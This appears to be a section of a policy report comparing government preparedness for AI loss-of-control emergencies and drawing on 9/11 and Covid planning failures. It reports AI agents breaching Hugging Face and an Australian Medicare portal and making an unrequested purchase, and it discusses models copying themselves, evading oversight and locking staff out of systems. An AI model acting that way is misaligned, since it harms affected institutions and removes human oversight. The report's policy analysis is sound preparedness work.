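On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to make sure the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

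That phrase covers behavior that could lead to loss of control, but also much smaller failures, such as a model that opens a file it should have left alone and stops when told to. The accord does not cover what happens if a company finds the problem and cannot stop it.

The monitoring is the first of four layers of control. In the others, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. All four layers operate within the company or under its contracts, and none includes a duty to alert the government.

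The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, and the companies will meet to develop standards themselves. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations later. Until then, the government cannot use the accord to order a company to shut down a model or let federal responders into its data centres.

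A company that honoured the accord would probably be less likely to lose control of a model, and its staff might notice sooner if it did. These are preventive benefits. The accord includes no guidance on whom a hospital should call if a runaway system locks its computers.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is more relevant to emergency planning. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

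Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the group will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other system failures. It will then recommend improvements to the government's response. "Other system failures" could include loss of control, but the reported description does not mention it. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* gives as its example cyberattacks that use AI, which are misuse rather than loss of control.

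The force's job is to coordinate, review and recommend. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that its charter, as described by the Wall Street Journal, refers to strengthening the response under existing authorities. These accounts mention no new power to order companies to do anything. The force's leaders keep the powers of their own offices, so Ferguson's commission can still, for example, investigate a company that misleads consumers. Using that kind of power takes months, and it applies to the company rather than the runaway system.

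None of the four named leaders comes from CISA, FEMA or the rest of the Department of Homeland Security, which would do much of the work under the existing plans. Clayton's office does lead intelligence support in the cyber plan. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will also deal with companies that run critical infrastructure. These companies would be among the first to need instructions. How large a part the emergency agencies have in the review may affect whether it produces response steps or mainly reporting rules.

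Clayton's public statements suggest that he sees AI harm largely as a matter for existing law. Asianet Newsable reports that in an interview on 30 September he rejected a pause on developing more advanced models and pointed to consumer-protection and product-liability laws. Trump has argued that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, and the police can arrest criminals, but neither man's argument covers an incident in which the system is still running even though the company has been careful and nobody has committed a crime.

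Clayton also compared AI with aviation, where the government promoted the industry and safety at the same time. He has not said that the comparison extends to emergency planning, but it could support such planning, because aviation safety depends on investigators, reporting rules and airport crash drills as well as careful manufacturers.

The group's report is due in 120 days, or around 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. By 7 October 2026 the administration had announced no response plan or exercise for loss of control under either the accord or the force, but the force was then only three days old.

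CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025, could supply some of the technical knowledge for such a plan. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers but cannot order a company to withdraw a model. On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The new wording gives no agency emergency duties, though the definition could later affect which systems a reporting rule or response plan covers.

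| Document or body | Date | AI scenarios named | Lead body | Loss of control covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Response Framework and annexes | 2019 (framework) | None | Varies by function | No |
| National Cyber Incident Response Plan, draft update | December 2024 | None | CISA, FBI and the intelligence director's office | Not named, but a human attacker is not required |
| CISA's AI playbook | January 2025 | Security incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems | CISA | No |
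| AI Action Plan, incident-response passage | July 2025 | AI system failures and vulnerabilities | CAISI and CISA, for preparation only | No |
| RAND assessment under the 2022 Act | October 2024 | AI worsening other catastrophes; disempowerment | Homeland Security and FEMA | Partly assessed; no public response annex |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Loss of control, weaponization, threats to infrastructure | Energy Department | Named, but not law |
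| California's SB 53 | In force January 2026 | Loss of control; evading control; deceiving the developer | California Office of Emergency Services | Named, with reporting duties but no response steps |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | Unintended hacking or access by models | The companies | Prevention only, and voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October 2026 | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and system failures | Jay Clayton | Not named; report due about February 2027 |

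## Which other governments name AI loss of control, and what have they prepared?

The United Kingdom, China and the European Union all name AI loss of control in official texts, but none of them appears to have published a plan for responding to it. The UK has come closest, announcing in October 2026 that officials were working on how to respond to serious incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. China lists AI security incidents in its national emergency plan, and the EU expects developers to report serious incidents, but neither has explained in public how its own responders would contain a system that humans can no longer control.

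### United Kingdom

The British government named loss of control as a risk more than two years before Dan Jarvis told parliament about the science department's AI risk register. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, a government announcement from November 2023, listed risks for the institute to study, from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely", which the government called extreme but very unlikely. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

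Both statements were about research. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked the science department what mechanisms coordinated preparedness across government for AI loss of control.

In his reply of 5 March, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, Kanishka Narayan said that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously. He said the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, was studying abilities that could help AI evade human control and how prone models were to take misaligned actions. It was also distributing up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. The government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. The answer was incomplete because Narayan did not name a committee, a lead department or a plan.

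This research could help emergency planners decide which warning signs matter, but it is not a response plan. Narayan's silence doesn't prove that no mechanism existed, since ministers often answer narrowly and some arrangements may be secret. But the government publicly names the departments that lead on pandemics and power cuts, so Narayan could have named a lead department for loss of control without revealing anything sensitive.

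#### The package of 12 October 2026

Parliament returned to the subject after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 4 September the chair of the Commons science committee asked the AI minister, in a letter published by UK Parliament, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether they were adequate, and whether developers' voluntary commitments were still enough.

The government announced several measures on 12 October. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) names "AI loss of control risk" and explains it as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. The government said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from this and other AI risks. Officials had treated AI as a long-term pressure in the *Chronic risks analysis*,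 but the October announcement connects loss of control to particular services that could fail.

The Cabinet Office said that work was under way with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It warned that a major incident of this kind could develop faster and spread more widely than those governments are designed to handle, and that responders would need new expertise and capabilities.

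That warning matters because officials could have claimed that the existing cyber plans were enough. However, they had not yet produced a replacement. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) described the package as including "new incident response", but the government announced only work on a new response. It gave no completion date and did not choose a lead body. The Cabinet Office, the institute, the NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport issued the announcement jointly.

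The plan would depend on which body leads. The NCSC already helps organisations deal with cyber attacks. The institute knows more about how the models behave, but it is a research organisation. The Cabinet Office can coordinate departments but would depend on others for technical advice. If the plan didn't name a lead, officials would lose time choosing one after an incident began.

The phrase "incidents involving AI agents" could also cover misuse, malfunction and loss of control. One plan could deal with all three, since responders may not know at first which one they face, but it would still need separate steps for loss of control.

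In his speech on the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to use every power available to the government and to legislate wherever necessary. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that he expected Britain's cyber defences to fail at some point and pointed to an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reports that Jarvis, the security minister, would lead a cross-government programme against cyber attacks.

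Stronger cyber defences would help against some runaway systems. The government's two pilots had used AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in its systems, and neither a criminal nor an AI agent can exploit a vulnerability once it is fixed. But the maintenance system in the data-centre example did not need to break in, because staff had already given it access. Fixing vulnerabilities might stop it from reaching other computers, but would not restore the staff's access to their own.

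The institute's usefulness in an emergency also depends on how well it knows the models. LBC reports that the White House barred the UK from accessing the latest models from major American companies, then reversed the ban after Narayan lobbied against it. British scientists could then test those models, including Google's Gemini. A response plan that relies on the institute's knowledge would be weaker if another government could cut off access again.

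The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, criticised the package for containing no new power, timetable or duty on developers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced*). The criticism fits the government's wording, which is mostly about exploring and examining options. The government called the measures first steps. They moved the UK closer to passing the third test, which requires a lead body and response steps, but the UK still does not pass it.

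#### Who would have to report an incident?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten cyber security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It would also extend those rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The bill did not cover government services, but ministers promised an amendment that would commit them to reviewing whether it should.

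The regulations that the bill amends define an incident by its effect on the security of computers and networks, so an operator would not need to find an attacker before reporting one. If the maintenance system locked staff out of a British data centre, the operator would have an incident to report even though no criminal was involved.

The duty would not apply to the company that developed the model unless it also ran a data centre or another regulated service. If one of the company's models copied itself out of a laboratory and onto rented computers abroad, British officials might receive no report under the bill until the model disrupted a hospital or a power company, by which time it would be harder to contain.

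The October package could close part of this gap. The Cabinet Office said the government would look at how to identify and report near misses as well as serious AI incidents. A model that tried to copy itself and failed would be a near miss, and a report about it could give officials time to prepare. But the government said it would work out the details with "the operators who would need to deliver them", which suggests the duties would fall more on hospitals and utilities than on AI developers. Woollacott reports a similar concern that the reporting duties might apply only to operators of essential services.

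Officials need the means to act on the reports they receive. On 18 November, five weeks after the October package, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in British AI regulation. The committee considered the main tools for handling a loss-of-control incident to be still missing, including statutory powers to gain access to models, mandatory incident reporting, enforceable containment and a power to stop.

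#### The AI Security Institute's letter of 29 November 2026

The clearest official British warning about losing control of AI came in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, a four-page letter signed by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). It is dated 29 November, and the government published it the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026).

Burnham read its main conclusion to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes two further judgements from the letter: that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable evidence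 they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

The AI Security Institute was concerned about companies using AI to develop AI. Its *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, describes a feedback loop in which more capable systems can do more of the research, and that research can produce even more capable systems. If the loop needs no human involvement, it is called recursive self-improvement. Progress might then be too fast for people to keep up with measuring what models can do, assessing the risks and testing safety measures.

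Control could weaken well before the process was fully automatic. Inc. Russia, a business magazine that summarised the letter, explains that if AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. Errors that those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models.

The letter's evidence came from three years of the institute's research and from data shared by OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. Claude models, under human supervision, did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher oversaw almost six eight-hour working days of AI agent work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

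These figures show that companies are delegating more research to AI, but they don't show how close anyone is to losing control. Many of the figures come from the companies' own internal assessments. Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model. The institute acknowledged that progress might slow because of shortages of computing power or training data, or because AI systems struggle to interpret ambiguous results.

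According to the letter, companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Governments could therefore learn late what the models can do. A response plan that took effect only when a company released a model to the public would not cover a model that escaped from the company's own computers before then.

The institute planned to publish draft voluntary standards for monitoring advanced models, making automated research more transparent and managing risk. These could make loss of control less likely and easier to notice. According to the published accounts, the letter neither scores the likelihood and impact of a particular incident nor sets out what responders should do. It strengthens the case that the UK passes the first test, but it does not meet the second. "Highly uncertain" is an honest description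 of the institute's confidence, but it doesn't give officials a likelihood to place on the risk matrix.

#### The Cabinet committee

Burnham announced a new AI Cabinet Committee on 30 November and said he would chair it. The Prime Minister's Office said its purpose was to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing the technology safely. The committee could become the coordinating mechanism the parliamentarian asked about in February, because a prime minister can order departments to write a plan and settle disputes between them. But its stated purpose is to make policy, and the announcement gave it no role in an emergency.

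Burnham also proposed four international guardrails. The first is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. The second is that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. The other two are independent checks on developers and keeping AI from people who would misuse it. He hoped that the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, would agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these guardrails at its summit in November 2027, although he accepted that the world could not wait until then to act.

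The guardrail about stepping in describes what a response plan should achieve, but not who would step in if a company tried and failed.

At the time, ministers were also dealing with a cyber attack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take services offline the week before. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that Burnham said AI tools had enabled the attack, and that the authorities did not yet know who was behind it. Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. These were sensible responses, but they could lead officials to plan mainly for misuse of AI.

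The UK has money and expertise to draw on. The latest budget provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. WSOC-TV puts the AI Security Institute's annual budget at about eight times its American counterpart's. The government also promised a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December. As of 30 November, the UK had passed the first test but not the second or third. None of these announcements mentioned an exercise that would count towards the fourth.

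### China

China has gone further than the United States in one respect, by listing AI security incidents in its main emergency plan, the National Emergency Response Plan. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the plan in February 2025. The American National Response Framework has no equivalent entry.

It is less clear what counts as an AI security incident. The entry does not name loss of control, but the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the entry could cover a system that resists being shut down, as well as a hacked model, a leak of personal data or a fault in a medical system. Officials may also have had chatbot content in mind, since Chinese regulation of chatbots has dealt heavily with what they produce.

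The plan is also general. It groups emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and threats to public security, and relies on more detailed plans from ministries and local governments. No detailed plan for AI security incidents appears to be public. Without one, the entry shows that Chinese leaders consider AI a possible source of emergencies, but not who would contain a runaway system or how.

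China's emergency system normally makes local authorities responsible first, and higher levels of government take over as an emergency grows. This works well for a flood or an earthquake, which happens in a particular place. An AI system with copies in several provinces would be harder to assign to one local authority, and the authority that noticed it first might have no power over data centres in the other provinces. A plan for AI loss of control would probably need to put a national body in charge from the start.

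In the meantime, Chinese officials could use the 2017 national plan for cyber security incidents. Its definition of a cyber incident, like the American one, does not require an attacker and includes harm caused by defects in hardware and software. The plan could therefore help with damage to computers, though it predates the present generation of AI systems.

Loss of control appears explicitly in a different document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The first edition, from September 2024, warned that a future AI system might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle and linked such a loss to threats to human survival. The framework's description is close to the active kind of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also includes autonomous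 replication.

China's national computer emergency response team, which helps coordinate responses to cyber incidents, led the work on version 2.0 of the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This makes the framework more significant for emergency planning than most technical guidance, because the people who would probably help handle an incident have already considered loss of control.

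The framework names loss of control, but it is guidance on reducing risk, aimed largely at those who develop, provide and use AI. It does not assign emergency duties to ministries or local governments, and it cannot direct a response. The national emergency plan has that authority but does not clearly name loss of control. A detailed AI plan under it could do both. Based on public information, China passes the first test through the framework but falls short of the other three.

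### European Union

The introductory text of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, touches on loss of control. It mentions models that copy themselves and problems in keeping models aligned with what people intend. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models should always assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

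Under the code, developers identify how a model could cause each risk, test it for relevant abilities and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they release it. They report their assessments to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The AI Office may therefore have better evidence about loss of control than most governments do. But the code does not provide for the published official estimate that the second test requires.

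Developers who sign the code also commit to reporting serious incidents. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Incident | First report due after the developer learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cyber security breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
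| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The EU code's entry for a model that copies its own weights elsewhere is unusually useful for planners because a developer would report the escape even if nobody had been hurt. California's definition of loss of control requires death or injury. But five days is a long time to wait for a report if the model is making further copies. The commitment also falls on the developer, who may not know what has happened if a customer was running the model.

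Some companies have not signed the code, including Meta, which refused. The AI Act separately requires all developers of the most advanced models, including those that reject the code, to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it does not set detailed deadlines as the code does.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. This goes beyond what the American authorities can do through voluntary agreements. But the power applies to companies selling a product, so a recall would stop customers from obtaining the model and could require the developer to cooperate, but would not remove copies that the model had placed on other people's computers.

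In June 2025, EU member states adopted a cyber blueprint, which describes how national authorities and EU bodies should work together in a large cyber crisis. The EU's Integrated Political Crisis Response arrangements bring governments together in major emergencies, whatever the cause. Either could be useful if a runaway AI system disrupted hospitals in several countries, but neither sets out steps for containing it.

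The two systems have no published connection. If a developer tells the AI Office that a model has escaped, someone must decide whether to alert national cyber authorities, ask data-centre companies to look for copies or call governments together. No public plan appears to assign these decisions for an AI loss-of-control incident. The AI Office could not run the response alone, because national governments keep the main responsibility for emergencies on their own territory. The EU passes the first test and has a strong reporting system, but it fails the third test.

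### Australia

The Australian Government Crisis Management Framework sets out how federal ministers and agencies coordinate in a crisis and assigns responsibility for particular hazards. The September 2024 edition does not list AI as a separate hazard. Adding an AI crisis plan to the framework, as one proposal suggests, would give the government a lead body and procedures without requiring a new crisis system.

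Until then, officials would probably have to treat a runaway system as a cyber incident. Australia's National Cyber Security Coordinator already coordinates the government's response to major cyber incidents, so officials would have someone to contact. These arrangements would probably have the same limits as the American cyber plan.

AI loss of control became more than a hypothetical problem in 2026, when an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. LBC describes the incident as a rogue agent hacking a government website and accessing private data. The Australian government said it knew of no personal medical records being accessed and had no evidence of a wider compromise.

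This is reassuring about the damage, and the breach would probably count as a deviation on the scale proposed by Stix and colleagues. But an emergency plan would have to specify who could order OpenAI to stop the agent and what would happen if the company could not. The breach also affected planning abroad, since Narayan cited it when he announced the British work on AI agents.

Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025. The institute can test models and advise officials, but those duties alone do not meet the third test. The 2024 crisis framework passes none of the four tests for loss of control.

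### International declarations

Many governments without a detailed text of their own have named the risk jointly. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China and Australia, recognised "unintended issues of control" as a source of substantial risk. The G7 countries, including Canada and Japan, mentioned self-replicating models in their October 2023 code of conduct for developers. The Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, whose signatories included Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, gave more detail, naming systems that evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission. These declarations are enough to pass the first test, which requires little of a government. None of them sets out a joint emergency response.

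| Government | Document | Wording used | Tests met |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Announcement of the AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | "humanity losing control of AI completely" | Named |
| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office package, October 2026 | "AI loss of control risk" | Named; work on a response under way |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute letter, November 2026 | AI could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control it | Named |
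| China | National Emergency Response Plan, February 2025 | AI security incidents | None clearly |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Preventing loss of control | Named |
| European Union | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Loss of control as a systemic risk | Named; developers report incidents |
| Australia | Crisis Management Framework, September 2024 | No separate AI hazard | None |
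| Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea | Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Evading human oversight; autonomous replication | Named |

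## Why has the scenario been left out?

Governments have named AI loss of control in official texts since at least 2023, so they can't have left it out of their emergency plans simply because nobody thought of it. Judging by the public record, it's more likely that they never gave anyone the job of planning for it. Officials may also have decided that the event was too unlikely to plan for. The British government called the most extreme version very unlikely in 2023, but no government appears to have published an assessment that explains such a judgement.

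Studies of earlier disasters offer several explanations of why governments fail to prepare for dangers that someone has already pointed out, and each explanation, if true, would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Officials did not imagine the event | Official texts never mention it, or mention it without working out how it would unfold |
| Officials missed the warnings among many others | Specific warnings reached officials mixed with false or conflicting ones |
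| Nobody was responsible | Several bodies know about the risk, but none has a duty to plan for it |
| Officials prepared for a different version | Officials treat the plan for a similar event as sufficient |
| Officials judged it too unlikely | An assessment exists that considered the event and gave reasons for rejecting it |

### Failure of imagination

The phrase "failure of imagination" became well known through the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of its final report, the commission blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It also wrote that a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined", so by a failure of imagination it did not mean that nobody had thought of the idea.

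In August 1999, intelligence analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a suicide hijacking as something Osama bin Laden's followers might do. They judged it unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners at the North American air defence command considered an exercise scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

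In 1998, Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, held an exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send fighter jets but would first need rules of engagement from the president, and no mechanism existed for getting those rules. The exercise ended without a clear solution.

The government had not done the work needed to turn an idea into a defence. Intelligence agencies had developed a method for this in the decades after Pearl Harbor. Analysts think through how a surprise attack might happen, identify signs that someone is preparing one, collect intelligence on those signs, and adopt defences or at least ways of getting an earlier warning. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not applied the method to aircraft used as weapons. The commission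 believed that if the center had, analysts would soon have seen that the terrorists needed someone who could fly a large jet, and that flight training was a sign to watch for.

In August 2001, the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The CIA's leaders received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on the warning system because nobody had set it up to look for flight students. The commission recommended making imagination a routine, even bureaucratic, task of government. Otherwise, foresight depends on individuals such as Richard Clarke, who said his concern about aircraft came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence warnings.

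Governments have begun this work for AI with the scenarios in the British science department's risk register and China's AI safety framework. The Institute for Security and Technology has gone further by proposing seven signs to monitor, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and acquiring resources without authorisation. Some reporting rules would give officials in California and the EU information about such signs.

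The last part of the method is largely missing, because no published plan connects specific warning signs to specific responses. Planners could look for constraints like the hijackers' need for a pilot. An AI system that copies itself needs powerful computers, and it may have to pass an identity check to rent them. Officials could agree in advance with cloud companies on what to do if a system passed such a check without permission. This gap supports the commission's version of the explanation, although the simpler version, that nobody had the idea, is wrong.

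### Warnings among other signals

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who studied the attack on Pearl Harbor, gave a more sympathetic account of why officials miss warnings. In a passage that the 9/11 Commission quotes, she wrote that a signal is always clear after a disaster, but beforehand it is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". In 1941, American officials had excellent intelligence that Japan was about to attack, but they thought the most likely targets were in Southeast Asia. Before the 9/11 attacks, the problem was the number of warnings. Richard Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens or even hundreds of thousands of warnings.

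Warnings about AI loss of control also compete for attention with warnings about bias, misinformation and misuse. Individual incidents are ambiguous. The unrequested purchase by OpenAI's agent Operator could have been an ordinary error or an early sign of something worse. The Institute for Security and Technology includes gradual changes in a model's behaviour among its seven warning signs, but many such changes will be harmless.

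Ambiguous signals explain missed warnings better than they explain the absence of plans. Officials need to know roughly where and when an attack will happen to prevent it, but they can write a contingency plan without that information. They plan for floods without knowing which river will burst its banks, and they could plan for a runaway AI system without knowing which company will build it. Ambiguous signals are more likely to cause trouble later, when officials have to decide whether an incident is serious enough to activate the plan.

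### A risk that nobody owns

Max Bazerman's *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* defines a predictable surprise as an event that catches an organisation off guard even though its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate it and its consequences. Bazerman developed the idea with Michael Watkins, and they trace such surprises to cognitive, organisational and political causes.

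The cognitive causes are common errors of judgement. People expect the future to be better than the evidence warrants, interpret blame and fairness in their own favour, give too little weight to the future, prefer to leave things as they are, and neglect dangers they have not experienced. They also tend to consider harm from action worse than harm from inaction. Bazerman describes an experiment in which many participants refused to vaccinate children against a disease because the vaccine would cause some deaths, even though refusing would lead to five more deaths overall. Officials planning for AI loss of control might face a similar choice. Disconnecting a hospital's computers to contain an AI system could harm patients, and a minister might be reluctant to approve that in advance even if waiting would probably harm more people.

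The timing of British policy fits a bias towards neglecting unseen dangers, but doesn't show that this bias caused the delay. The government named loss of control in 2023 but announced work on a response only in October 2026, after the breaches by OpenAI's agents. Careful officials without the bias might also have waited for better evidence and acted when they got it.

The organizational causes involve divided responsibility. No US agency was specifically responsible for preventing an attack like the one in September 2001, and Bazerman notes that the FBI, the CIA, the FAA, the White House and Congress each had some of the necessary information. When responsibility is divided this way, people find it safest to keep to their own jobs, and leaders seldom get credit for averting a disaster that the public never knew was possible. The 9/11 Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists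 who each order tests, with no attending physician to make them work as a team.

Knowledge of AI is spread across the British and American bodies that test models, defend computers and coordinate emergencies. None of them has a published duty to lead the response to an AI system that has escaped control.

The British system shows the difference it makes to have a department responsible for a risk. In its 2025 update on reforms after the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government says that the Cabinet Office has written an internal operational plan for each catastrophic risk with the department responsible. Each plan sets out people's roles, the information they will need and a rough threshold at which the Cabinet Office takes charge. The Cabinet Office and lead departments also chair boards that review plans for individual sectors and can refer problems to a committee of ministers.

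A risk that officials do not classify as catastrophic gets none of this automatically. This creates a circular problem for loss of control, because a department has to argue for adding it, but no department is responsible for it until it is added. The science department seems best placed to make that argument, since it has already written scenarios.

Bazerman's political causes are harder to show here. He argues that small groups with a lot at stake have more influence than a large public with a weak interest, and that companies can delay action by calling for more study or exaggerating uncertainty. AI developers would bear some of the cost of reporting rules and shutdown orders, and the White House Accord leaves them to develop the standards themselves. This is consistent with industry influence, but it isn't evidence that any company opposed an emergency plan. Such a plan would probably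 cost developers much less than limits on what they may build.

#### Noticing and acting

To prevent a predictable surprise, leaders have to recognise the threat, make it a priority and mobilise resources against it. The British government has recognised the threat of loss of control and begun to make it a priority, but neither it nor the US government has published a response plan.

A government can also recognize a risk only in part. Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014) quotes Bazerman as saying that the truth often lies between not noticing a problem and noticing it but not acting. The experts who advise the Institute for Security and Technology on AI risk thought that AI companies and researchers were working on the details of loss of control while policymakers generally did not know what it was. A specialist unit can include the risk in an official document that emergency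 planners never read.

Loss of control does not fully meet Bazerman's standard for a predictable surprise, which requires little doubt that a large disaster is coming, even if its details are uncertain. He thought climate change met that standard. Experts on AI still disagree about whether a system could escape control at all, and calling loss of control a predictable surprise would assume that one could. The same biases and gaps in responsibility could still delay preparation. Bazerman also warns against explaining any failure by a single cause. For example, a department made responsible for planning might still produce very little if the government gave it no money or political support.

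### Preparing for the wrong version

Governments can prepare seriously for one form of a threat and still be unready for another. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". For years, British officials had ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious emergency risk. In their 2019 assessment, the reasonable worst-case scenario for influenza was that half the population would fall ill and 820,000 people would die. The scenario for other new infectious diseases, based on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, had only 200 deaths.

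Covid-19 was a new coronavirus that spread as widely as pandemic influenza, and neither scenario covered that combination. Officials had assumed that influenza would represent all pandemics well enough. They had also planned mainly to cope with mass illness rather than to stop the disease spreading, so the country had no testing, tracing and isolation system that it could expand quickly. Hallett disagreed with some witnesses who called the pandemic unforeseeable, because SARS and MERS, another coronavirus, had already shown that a coronavirus pandemic was possible.

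Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach to the inquiry. She said that a government cannot plan for everything, so it should use risk assessment to decide which capabilities it needs and then adapt them quickly. Her secretariat did not realistically have the capacity to develop multiple pandemic scenarios. Hallett accepted that no government can foresee everything, but considered it a fundamental error to leave out a new disease on a pandemic scale. Hammond's point about capacity also applies to AI, since the staff who wrote a loss-of-control plan would have less time for other risks.

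An AI plan that covers only human attackers could repeat the mistake of pandemic plans built around influenza. Much of it would still help people cope with the disruption, but officials who expect a human attacker have less reason to prepare to find copies of a model, cut off the computers it has rented or quickly reach the engineers who understand it. These abilities would matter in an AI emergency much as testing and tracing mattered in 2020.

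The 9/11 Commission observed that government agencies sometimes match their capabilities to their mission by "defining away the hardest part of their job". A cyber agency would do this if it defined AI incidents as attacks by people who use AI. But judging by the Cabinet Office's October 2026 announcement, British officials no longer think the cyber plans are enough, so this explanation fits earlier years better.

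Planners could also make the same mistake within a loss-of-control plan. If they assumed a model would escape from its developer's laboratory, they might concentrate on securing laboratories and have no plan for a maintenance system to which a data centre had already given its passwords. Hallett recommends planning for several scenarios, up to and beyond the reasonable worst case. The UK government has since promised to review how its risk assessment presents additional scenarios. It is also developing a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering that considers the country's ability to respond to a broader range of events.

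### Plans that only reassure

Writing a plan does not by itself enable a government to respond. In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke calls disaster plans that have no chance of working, but serve as "symbols of control, order, and stability", "fantasy documents". Mauro F. Guillén's 2001 review of the book recounts the example of the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which set out who would replace dead managers and what transport would be available. Members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read letters.

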